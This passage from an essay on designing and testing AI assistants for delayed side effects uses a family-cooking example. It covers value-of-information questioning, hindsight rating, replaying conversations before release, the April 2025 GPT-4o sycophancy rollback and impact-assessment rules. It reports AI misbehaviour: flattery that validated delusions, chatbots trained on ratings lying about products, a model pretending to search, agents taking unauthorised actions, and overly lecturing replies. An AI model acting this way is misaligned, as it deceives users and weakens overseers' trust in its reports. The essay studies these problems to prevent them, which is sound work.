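maximum regret = the most it could lose, whatever the user permits, by asking this query instead of the best other query of the same size

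and asks the query with the lowest figure.

Suppose the home assistant is allowed to ask about only one thing. Its best plan would save five hours a week but would change both the cooking evenings and the kitchen layout. Another plan would save three hours and change only the family's Saturday trip to the market. If the assistant asks about cooking, even a yes doesn't help, because it still isn't allowed to change the layout. The maximum regret is three hours, which it could have saved by asking about the market. Asking about the market is better because its maximum regret is zero, even though cooking matters more to the family.

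In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the method's advantage over simpler ones was largest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. Every trial included a safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same team, covers cases with no known safe route. Its method aims to find one, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

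Maximum regret takes no account of how likely each answer is, or of how much the question bothers the user. A designer with estimates of both can compare them directly. Suppose taking over dinner is worth 5 points if the family sees cooking as a chore and −20 if they value it, while leaving dinner alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that they value it, then

value of a truthful answer = 5 × (1 − p) − max(0, 5 − 25p)

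The first term is the expected value of asking the family whether they see cooking as a chore, and taking over only if they do. The second is the expected value of the assistant acting on its best guess without asking.

| Chance that the family values cooking | Best guess | Expected value of guessing | Expected value with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Take over | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
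| 10% | Take over | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | Leave alone | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | Leave alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an interruption loses the family 1 point, the assistant should ask when the chance is 10%, 20% or 50%. The answer is most valuable at 20%, where the assistant is fairly confident that the family sees cooking as a chore but would do a lot of harm if it were wrong. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes another rule, in which the system stops asking once its maximum regret falls to an acceptable level.

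### Language models and incomplete requests

Several research teams now use this kind of calculation to decide when a language-model agent should ask a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

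In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, works out what it would do next, and estimates how much the result would improve. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On ADAPT, a 2025 benchmark of household tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked by about 6 percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

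Language models simulated the users in these tests, and unlike people, they don't get tired of answering questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often acted first and let them correct it. This works for a bad menu, which the family can reject the same evening, but it works poorly for the cooking evenings, because the family may not notice a problem for months.

Models that don't calculate the value of a question tend to ask poor questions or none at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes agents' tendency to ask safe, generic questions that produce little information. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to recognise when a person's stated preferences don't determine what to do. An agent built on such a model may take an action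 nobody authorised and present it as what the user wanted. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with information missing, and their questions varied widely in how much they could have helped.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research showing that people do worse on a task if an interruption comes at a bad moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

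An agent can sometimes work out an unstated requirement without asking. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simple-sounding requests with hidden requirements. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement for 48.3% of the requests.

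This figure is weak evidence about everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and another passed. Newer models may also do better. The more important limit for second-order effects is that an agent could discover every hidden requirement in these scenarios by looking around, for instance by checking whether a backup existed. An agent couldn't learn from the family's calendar and shopping list that they like being in the kitchen together.

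### What behaviour cannot settle

Inferring preferences from behaviour depends on an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot supply that assumption. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and very different pairs can produce it:

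- The family values cooking together and organises its evenings well.
- The family hates cooking together and always does the opposite of what it wants.
- The family has no preferences at all and cooks by reflex.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost no complexity, so the explanation that the family hates cooking is about as simple as the explanation that they value it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true account is more complicated than the reflex account because it has to describe human biases in detail.

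Nobody would conclude that the family hates cooking and does it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can rule this out because they share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For example, Gorman and Armstrong point out that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Designers can build in such assumptions, and language models have probably picked up many from human writing. Inference is therefore still possible despite this result, but its conclusions depend partly on assumptions that data can't check. These assumptions matter most where people disagree. If the family had often ordered pizza on Thursdays while saying they wished they cooked more, one observer would see weakness of will and another a reasonable preference for pizza.

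Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that could exploit people's weaknesses as well as serve their tastes. Each day it chose one video from 1,000, some of which used tricks such as cliffhangers that kept people watching without adding to their enjoyment. With a version that had information about users' tastes and weaknesses, users finished about 77% of the videos, at an average value to them of −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else. With a version that chose the video each user would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, at an average value of about +3. A designer who counted only finished videos would pick the first version. Gorman and Armstrong invented the users and assumed the tricks were worthless to them, so the figures illustrate the mistake but don't show how common it is.

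### Questions people cannot answer well

Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with details as trivial as question order. People's answers about a way of life they have never tried, such as a year without cooking, are likely to be even less reliable. Surveys about which activities people want to keep have the same weakness.

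Suppose half the families who value cooking would tell the assistant they wouldn't miss it. In the earlier calculation, the value of asking at a 20% chance falls from 4 points to 2. At a 50% chance it falls from 2.5 to zero, because the assistant should leave the cooking alone even if the family tells it to go ahead. Better-informed answers would restore some of that value, which is one reason to let people try a change, or see its likely consequences, before they decide.

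Small risks can add up even when none of them justifies a question. Suppose a home has fifty shared habits, each with a 2% chance of being one whose loss would harm the family by 20 points. Asking about a habit is worth 0.4 points and the interruption loses 1, so the assistant should never ask. Asking about all fifty would lose 50 points to save 20 on average. But if the assistant takes over all fifty, the average family loses one habit it valued, and if the risks are independent, about 64% of families lose at least one.

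Asking about many habits in a single question would take less effort. The assistant could list the things it has recorded family members doing together and ask which ones they want to keep doing themselves. The family might well tick cooking even though they hadn't thought to mention it. But to make that list, the assistant would have to record who is in the kitchen each evening, and some families would reasonably refuse.

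## Testing for delayed effects before and after release

A designer can try to simulate the consequences of a change before release or measure them afterwards, instead of asking people to predict them.

### Judging advice by its results

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with shopping advice. They scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper required. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

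Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and scores a purchase 1 if the set has 8K, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if they buy nothing. The shop has no 8K sets. A chatbot that says so gets a score of 0. If another chatbot claims that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, they expect a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the lie gets a better rating than the truth. The score drops to −1 once the television arrives, but a developer who trains on the rating given before delivery still rewards the lie.

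Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. The shopper, either a real person or a language model, talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another language model then simulates what follows, such as whether the television meets the requirement. The rater judges the conversation after seeing that outcome, and training uses this judgement. The simulation can contain errors, but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

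The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. They used a larger model to simulate the customers and the outcomes, and to judge the conversations. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered actual benefit, which ended below zero in the shopping task. Training on hindsight ratings, given after the simulated outcomes were known, raised both satisfaction and benefit.

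Two hundred people then shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
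| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. However, the purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more before their second rating, so that rating could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of buying a suitable television.

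The method is harder to apply to the family's cooking. In the simulated shop, a table of every product's features showed whether a purchase was a mistake, but nobody has such a table for a year without cooking. If the simulator is built as though cooking skill never fades, the rater sees a rested family with good dinners, and training rewards the assistant for taking over the cooking. The simulator's error misleads the rater even though the assistant has no reason to do so. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

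The rater also reads about the year without living through it. This protects the rater's tastes from the assistant, which could influence the family's tastes before they gave their Sunday ratings. But the rater can't discover, as some families would, that they like the new arrangement.

### Simulated users and replayed conversations

Designers can also test a finished model on simulated users, often over long conversations, to find problems that build up gradually. For example, a chatbot may encourage a lonely person to confide only in it.

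But a simulated user changes only based on its instructions and training data. A designer can tell it to lose interest in cooking after thirty evenings and then see whether the assistant starts handling breakfast too. This test shows how the assistant treats such a person, but not how many real people would lose interest.

Replaying real conversations removes some of this guesswork. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and use another model to check that reply for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release, which they can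 later check against the real rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Models also rarely classified the replays as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to its 5.4% for real ones, but for nearly all of the traditional tests.

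Forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and that the method could not measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, replay was not more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it did better on most of the rates that changed a lot. Its worst forecast was of how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

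Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what people asked mattered less, and the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the technical differences. This is mildly reassuring about user adaptation, but the models were similar and released within months of one another, and the researchers warn against extending the result to models with very different abilities.

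Replay has a more basic limit for second-order effects because people wrote the messages while using the old system. By replaying the family's requests from March, the company may learn that the new assistant offers to cook every Tuesday, but not what the family would request after accepting that offer for thirty Tuesdays. The OpenAI study regenerated only one reply per conversation. In early trials, generating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about how often the model misbehaves, and a family's habits could change without any misbehaviour.

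### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

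OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It tests many changes separately and then combines them. This update included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made flattery worse in some cases.

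The checks before release gave mixed evidence. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without live users, generally looked good. The A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users on the new version with those from users on the old one, also looked good. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were mainly concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify flattery as a problem. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process had no specific test for flattery.

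The numbers were favourable, but a few experienced people were uneasy. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, published on 2 May, dealt more with the decision to release the update. OpenAI said it would let problems of behaviour and personality block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding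 flattery tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

These changes address the gap that let this update through, but they would do less against a slow harm. Flattery was visible in single replies, so people noticed it within days, and replaying old conversations might have revealed it earlier if someone had been checking for it. If the update had made people a little less likely to ring a friend each month, two days of monitoring would not have detected it. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant thumbs-up, but it too can rise because people's tastes have adapted.

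### What system cards measured in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In an addendum to the card for GPT-5, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The reliance test checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. For its 2026 cards, OpenAI tested this with simulated users in long, deliberately difficult conversations and reported the share of replies that followed the rules.

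For emotional reliance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the previous model, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, compares one of ChatGPT's new models with the version it replaced:

| Replies that complied with the rules | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
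| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the drop for self-harm was statistically significant, but it meant that the share of rule-breaking replies had tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects in its online experiments, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Both results could be right, because difficult moments come up far more often in the simulated conversations than in ordinary use. Neither card has a section on flattery, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

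Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests on self-harm, disordered eating and misleading users, and reports that the model is comparable to its predecessor on user wellbeing. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less flattery than in the previous Sonnet model, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or lecture people excessively. A developer that measured only flattery would have missed the increase. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened, and that changing the chatbot's standing instructions largely dealt with the problem.

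These tests all score what models write. A chatbot could follow every rule on emotional reliance, and people could still come to depend on it because it is patient and available at three in the morning. To find out whether they do, a developer would have to measure what happens to users, including those who have stopped using the chatbot.

### Keeping some people on the old system

Suppose the home assistant's makers release a new version to 1% of homes, then 10%, then all of them, with two weeks between stages. A staged release limits the number of homes a fault can reach, and it works well for faults that people notice quickly, such as burnt dinners. But if the loss of cooking skill takes six months to show, it will appear about five months after every home has the new version.

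To detect slow changes, the company can keep some randomly chosen homes on the old version for a year. Both groups go through the same holidays, price rises and school terms, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the assistant. Comparing each family with its own past is much less reliable because so much else changes in a year, including model behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may partly explain this.

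Such a trial needs enough homes. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is roughly

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Ibrahim and colleagues found a 0.19-point gap in social satisfaction. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a gap of that size takes about 440 people per group. Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes about 44,000 per group, which a large company could manage but most outside researchers could not.

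The trial can miss the harm if the affected families leave. If 80 of 100 families rate their evenings at 6 out of 7 and the other 20 rate them at 2, the average is 5.2. Once those 20 families cancel, the average rises to 6, although nobody's evenings have improved. The company therefore has to keep surveying families after they cancel, and count their answers in the group they were first assigned to.

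The choice of what to randomise determines which effects the company can see:

| Design | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release with two weeks per stage | Faults that people notice quickly | Slow losses of skill or habit |
| Year-long trial that randomises homes | Slow changes within a home | Effects that spread between homes |
| Year-long trial that randomises neighbourhoods | Changes in visits, clubs and local customs | Changes across a whole country, and small effects, because there are fewer independent units to compare |
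| Removing the assistant from random homes after a year | Which losses people can reverse | Whether people would have been happier without ever having it |

A control group also misses the benefits if the new version is better, and its old version may lack later safety fixes. A company can reduce both problems by holding back only the feature it is worried about. In the family's case, every home would get the new calendar and grocery service, but some families would handle dinner themselves for the year.

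### When early results mislead

Few companies will want to wait a year before every release, so they look for an early measure that predicts the later outcome. The prediction can fail even if the early measure is accurate:

long-run effect = (b × short-run effect) + effect through other routes

Here b is the change in the long-run outcome that has usually followed each unit of change in the early measure. Suppose that in past trials, each extra hour of weekly rest in the first month led to a 0.3-point rise in satisfaction with family life a year later. The new assistant gives families three more hours of rest, so the company forecasts a gain of 0.9 points. But if the end of shared cooking lowers satisfaction by 1.2 points over the same year, the net result is a loss of 0.3 points. The past trials did not show this effect because nothing in them had stopped families cooking together.

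In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with Turkish students, for example, the ordinary chatbot improved practice marks, the early measure, by doing the work that students needed to do themselves to achieve the later result.

Measuring several early outcomes helps. If the company also records how many dinners families can cook unaided, it may see part of the loss in the first few months. It can then run a few trials for the full year and check whether the early measures predicted the results. That check covers only the kinds of change the company has already tried, and the next product may affect families in a new way.

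Even a trial that runs for years can also give the wrong answer about universal use. In the Wednesday study group, for example, an evening with all five members is worth 8 points to each, and only Ana prefers an AI tutor to that. Suppose a company studies many such groups and gives the tutor to one randomly chosen student in each.

In four groups out of five, the tutor goes to someone who still prefers the group, so everyone stays at 8. In the fifth, Ana gets it and stays at home, where her evening is worth 9, and the other four drop to 6. Students with the tutor average 8.2 and students without it average 7.6, so in the trial the tutor appears to produce a gain of 0.6. If every student gets one, the groups collapse and the average falls to 6.2, which is 1.8 below the original 8.

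Part of the apparent gain comes from harm to the students used for comparison. Randomising whole groups would correct the error, because the company would then compare groups where everyone has a tutor with groups where nobody does. This works as long as the effect stays within the group. If universities start to assume that every applicant has had a private tutor, students in every group are affected, and the company has no unaffected group left for comparison. Comparing regions that adopt the tutor at different times may help, but those regions usually differ in other ways.

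### Watching what the objective omits

No trial before release will cover everything, so the company also has to keep measuring afterwards. It already tracks rest and outings because the objective includes them. It should also monitor what the objective omits and the assistant might displace, starting with the activities people said they enjoyed when asked before the assistant arrived.

The company could ask a few thousand volunteers to answer a short monthly questionnaire, and ask some of them to occasionally cook a meal without help, so it wouldn't have to record every kitchen. Because volunteers may differ from other customers, the company should recruit them the same way in homes with and without the new version.

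The company should decide in advance what result would make it act. In April 2025 OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts after it had seen encouraging user data, when the doubts were easy to discount. Its later commitment to block releases on qualitative evidence is a real improvement, but its account sets no numerical thresholds. For the home assistant, the company could write down rules like these before release:

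| What the company measures | Trigger, compared with homes on the old version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cooking in families who used to enjoy it | One-third lower for two months in a row | Stop offering to take over dinner |
| Dinners that family members can cook unaided | One-fifth lower | Switch from cooking to helping with preparation |
| Time that family members spend together | 10% lower for three months in a row | Pause the release to new homes and interview families |
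| Complaints from family members who didn't set up the assistant | Twice as common | Require everyone's agreement before taking over a shared task |

These percentages are illustrative, and choosing real ones requires a trade-off. If a company tracks ten independent quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, every check has a 40% chance of producing at least one. Reducing each chance to 1% lowers the combined chance to about 10%, but a real loss then has to be larger, or last longer, before anyone responds. More false alarms are probably worth accepting for losses that people can't easily reverse. Someone who isn't responsible for the product's growth should also have the authority to act on a trigger, or the company may find reasons to dismiss each one.

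Old habits are much harder to restore than old software. OpenAI brought back the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a family that hasn't cooked for a year won't start again just because the assistant has been rolled back. The company may have to help them restart, and the neighbour who came round on soup nights may have made other plans. A sudden rollback can also do harm. If one parent has taken an evening job because dinner was always ready, the family now depends on the assistant, and the company would do better to let them choose when to change back.

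## Impact assessment by designers and affected people

The assistant's makers will monitor shared cooking only if somebody puts it on the list of things to watch. One way to draw up that list is an impact assessment, a structured inquiry into whom a system may affect and how. A team writes the first version while it can still change the design, and revises it once people are using the system. It records what the team expected and why, so that other people can check it and object.

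### Assessing the family assistant

Most teams would begin with the assistant's purpose, such as "gives busy households more rest and more outings". To find second-order effects, they also need to describe what people in these homes do between five and seven in the evening without the assistant, who takes part, and how much of it the assistant will do instead. If designers don't include the family's cooking at this stage, they probably never will. If a designer writes only "household prepares dinner, 65 minutes", later readers won't know that four people cook together, or that there was anything to protect.

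Next, the team lists the people affected. One parent set up the assistant, but it will also change the evenings of the other parent, both children and the neighbour who comes round on soup nights. The list also includes people less directly affected, such as the stallholder at the Saturday market and the drivers who deliver the groceries. For each person, the team notes what they might gain or lose and whether they could object. The younger child, for example, has the least say and may lose more skill than anyone else.

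The team then traces what could follow. Future Ripples, a workshop method that Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, used to study devices that transmit touch, gives this step a structure. Participants start from signs of change they have already noticed and turn one into a "what if" question. They write down its direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on outwards. For "what if the assistant makes dinner every night?", part of the result might look like this:

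| Direct consequence | How people respond | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to be in the kitchen at six | Each person eats when hungry | The family has no regular time to plan outings |
| Nobody practises cooking | The family loses skill and confidence | The family finds it hard to stop using the assistant |
| The kitchen is quiet | The neighbour stops coming round | He eats alone more often |
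| One parent has a free hour | That parent joins an evening class | The parent makes new friends but is out on Tuesdays |

The effects in the last row are mostly beneficial. Leaving out benefits distorts a team's assessment of the change as much as leaving out harms.

An outcome can be likely even when each chain of effects leading to it is unlikely. If each of three links in a chain has a 60% chance, the whole chain has a chance of only about 22%. But if four independent chains like this could each leave the family rarely eating together, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them does. It therefore makes sense to rate the outcome rather than each chain, since a long chain can look too unlikely to bother with on its own.

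### Rating the effects and choosing a design

Many teams multiply a severity score by a likelihood score. The table adds a third score, from 1 to 3, for how hard the effect is to reverse. All the scores are illustrative.

| Possible effect | Severity (1–5) | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity × likelihood | Difficulty of reversing (1–3) | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers obtain recordings from the kitchen | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
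| The wrong groceries arrive | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A family that enjoyed cooking together stops | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| The assistant leaves the oven on and starts a fire | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

A team with time to deal with two problems would choose the recordings either way, but taking reversibility into account would change its second choice from the groceries to the cooking.

The severity score for cooking depends on the period people imagine. One evening without cooking might get a 1, which lowers the final score to 12 and puts cooking third, while a whole year might get a 3, which raises the score to 36 and puts it first. The team should write the period beside every rating. It also needs separate entries for different homes, because the same change is a benefit in the house where one parent did nearly all the work.

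Such scores look more precise than they are, since a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes cards that help designers think about values. The cards originally had seven-point sliders, but 21 of the 30 designers surveyed questioned the scores. One asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The researchers removed the sliders. A team that keeps its scores can still use them to find disagreements if it writes down the reasons people give.

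The team then chooses what to change. If it has assessed only an assistant that takes over dinner, it can release, patch or abandon that design. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, recommend comparing many concepts side by side before committing to one. They wanted a process for comparing 10 to 20 concepts in no more than two hours, weighing benefits against technical, financial and ethical risks and the risk that nobody will use the product. For the family, the list might include an assistant that washes up and peels onions, one that cooks only when somebody asks, and one that teaches the children a recipe each week. The first might save much of the time and leave the cooking evenings intact.

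Finally, the team sets conditions for reopening the assessment. These would include the monitoring triggers for lost cooking and lost skill, any new feature that takes over another shared activity, and any new group of customers, such as older people who live alone. The assessment should name the person who has to reopen it.

### What the official instruments require

Organisations can take part of the procedure from the European Union's AI Act, which requires some of them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

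The assessment has six elements:

- the processes in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The Act almost certainly wouldn't cover the family's assistant. Its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and a family using AI at home for its own purposes isn't a "deployer" in the legal sense.

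Even if the duty applied, someone could complete all six elements without mentioning the cooking. They could write that the assistant runs every evening, that a parent approves each menu, and that the family can complain through the app. The loss belongs under "specific risks of harm", but the assessor would list it there only if they had already thought of it and were willing to treat it as a matter of fundamental rights. The second element could help, because an effect that looks trivial on one evening may look more serious once the assessor has written that the assistant runs "every evening, indefinitely".

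An organisation may also rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases". If the makers had assessed the assistant only in flats where one person cooks alone, that assessment would miss its effects on a family of four. Organisations have to update an assessment when they consider that one of its elements has changed, so an unnoticed change leads to no update.

In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. The assessment duty now applies from 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market or in use before that date, the duty applies only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

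The Omnibus also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Previously, the rights assessment had to complement the data protection assessment. Organisations may now copy from or refer to the data protection assessment wherever it already meets an Article 27 obligation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by digital rights groups that opposed the package, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that organisations may claim the data protection assessment covers everything.

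That worry applies to second-order effects. EDRi notes that automation can affect people's rights without any processing of personal data, and that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments. Such an assessment would probably deal well with recordings from the family's kitchen, but an assistant that recorded nothing could still end the cooking evenings. The amended text allows the shortcut only where the earlier document meets the obligation, so much depends on whether regulators check that it does.

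Canada's requirements are older and more mechanical. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. The levels depend partly on how long effects last and whether people can reverse them, criteria that are useful for assessing slow harms. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the responsible official to complete the assessment and release the results before the system goes into production. The directive covers administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone receives a benefit, so it doesn't apply to a system that changes people's habits without deciding anything about them.

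The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is broader. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society throughout a system's life. IEC (2025), its co-publisher, adds that it covers when to assess impacts, how to document the assessment and how to fit it into an organisation's risk management. The standard is meant for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the assistant's makers could follow it from the start of design.

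The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility. "Map" describes the context and identifies possible impacts, good and bad, drawing on past uses, incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. "Measure" tracks the risks, and "Manage" sets priorities and covers responses and monitoring after release.

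| Instrument | Who has to use it | When | Who receives the results | Would it cover the family's cooking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain organisations that use high-risk systems | Before first use, with updates | The market surveillance authority | No, because a home assistant is outside its scope |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Before production | The public | No, because the assistant makes no administrative decision |
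| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it | Throughout the system's life | The organisation decides | Yes, if somebody thinks of it |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it | Throughout the system's life | The organisation decides | Yes, if somebody thinks of it |

The legally binding rules focus on decisions that can deprive people of a loan, a job or a benefit. This focus is sensible, but it leaves most everyday products to voluntary methods, whose usefulness is limited by the list of effects the team comes up with.

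### Thinking of effects nobody has listed

Consequence scanning is probably the easiest way to extend the list. Doteveryone, a British think tank, published the method in 2019 for teams to use repeatedly during development. The team meets to discuss the intended and unintended consequences of a product or feature, which good ones to promote and which bad ones to mitigate. The meeting takes little time, but it draws only on the experience of the people in the room. If they all live alone and dislike cooking, they will record "nobody has to make dinner" as a benefit without looking for drawbacks.

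Scenario writing brings in people whose lives differ from the designers'. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, and to explain why those effects mattered to them. Because a story describes particular people on a particular day, someone writing about the assistant might mention who is cooking without meaning to make a point about it. The method still relies on writers imagining lives they haven't led.

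Value sensitive design is a fuller approach, in which researchers identify the people a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and the values at stake. They then study those people and examine how technical choices support or damage the values. The approach has produced a toolkit called the Envisioning Cards, which Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues describe. The cards prompt designers to consider stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. For the home assistant, a time card might lead someone to imagine the younger child leaving home at eighteen, unable to cook. A pervasiveness card might lead them to imagine an assistant in every house on the street, leaving the neighbour with no soup night to attend.

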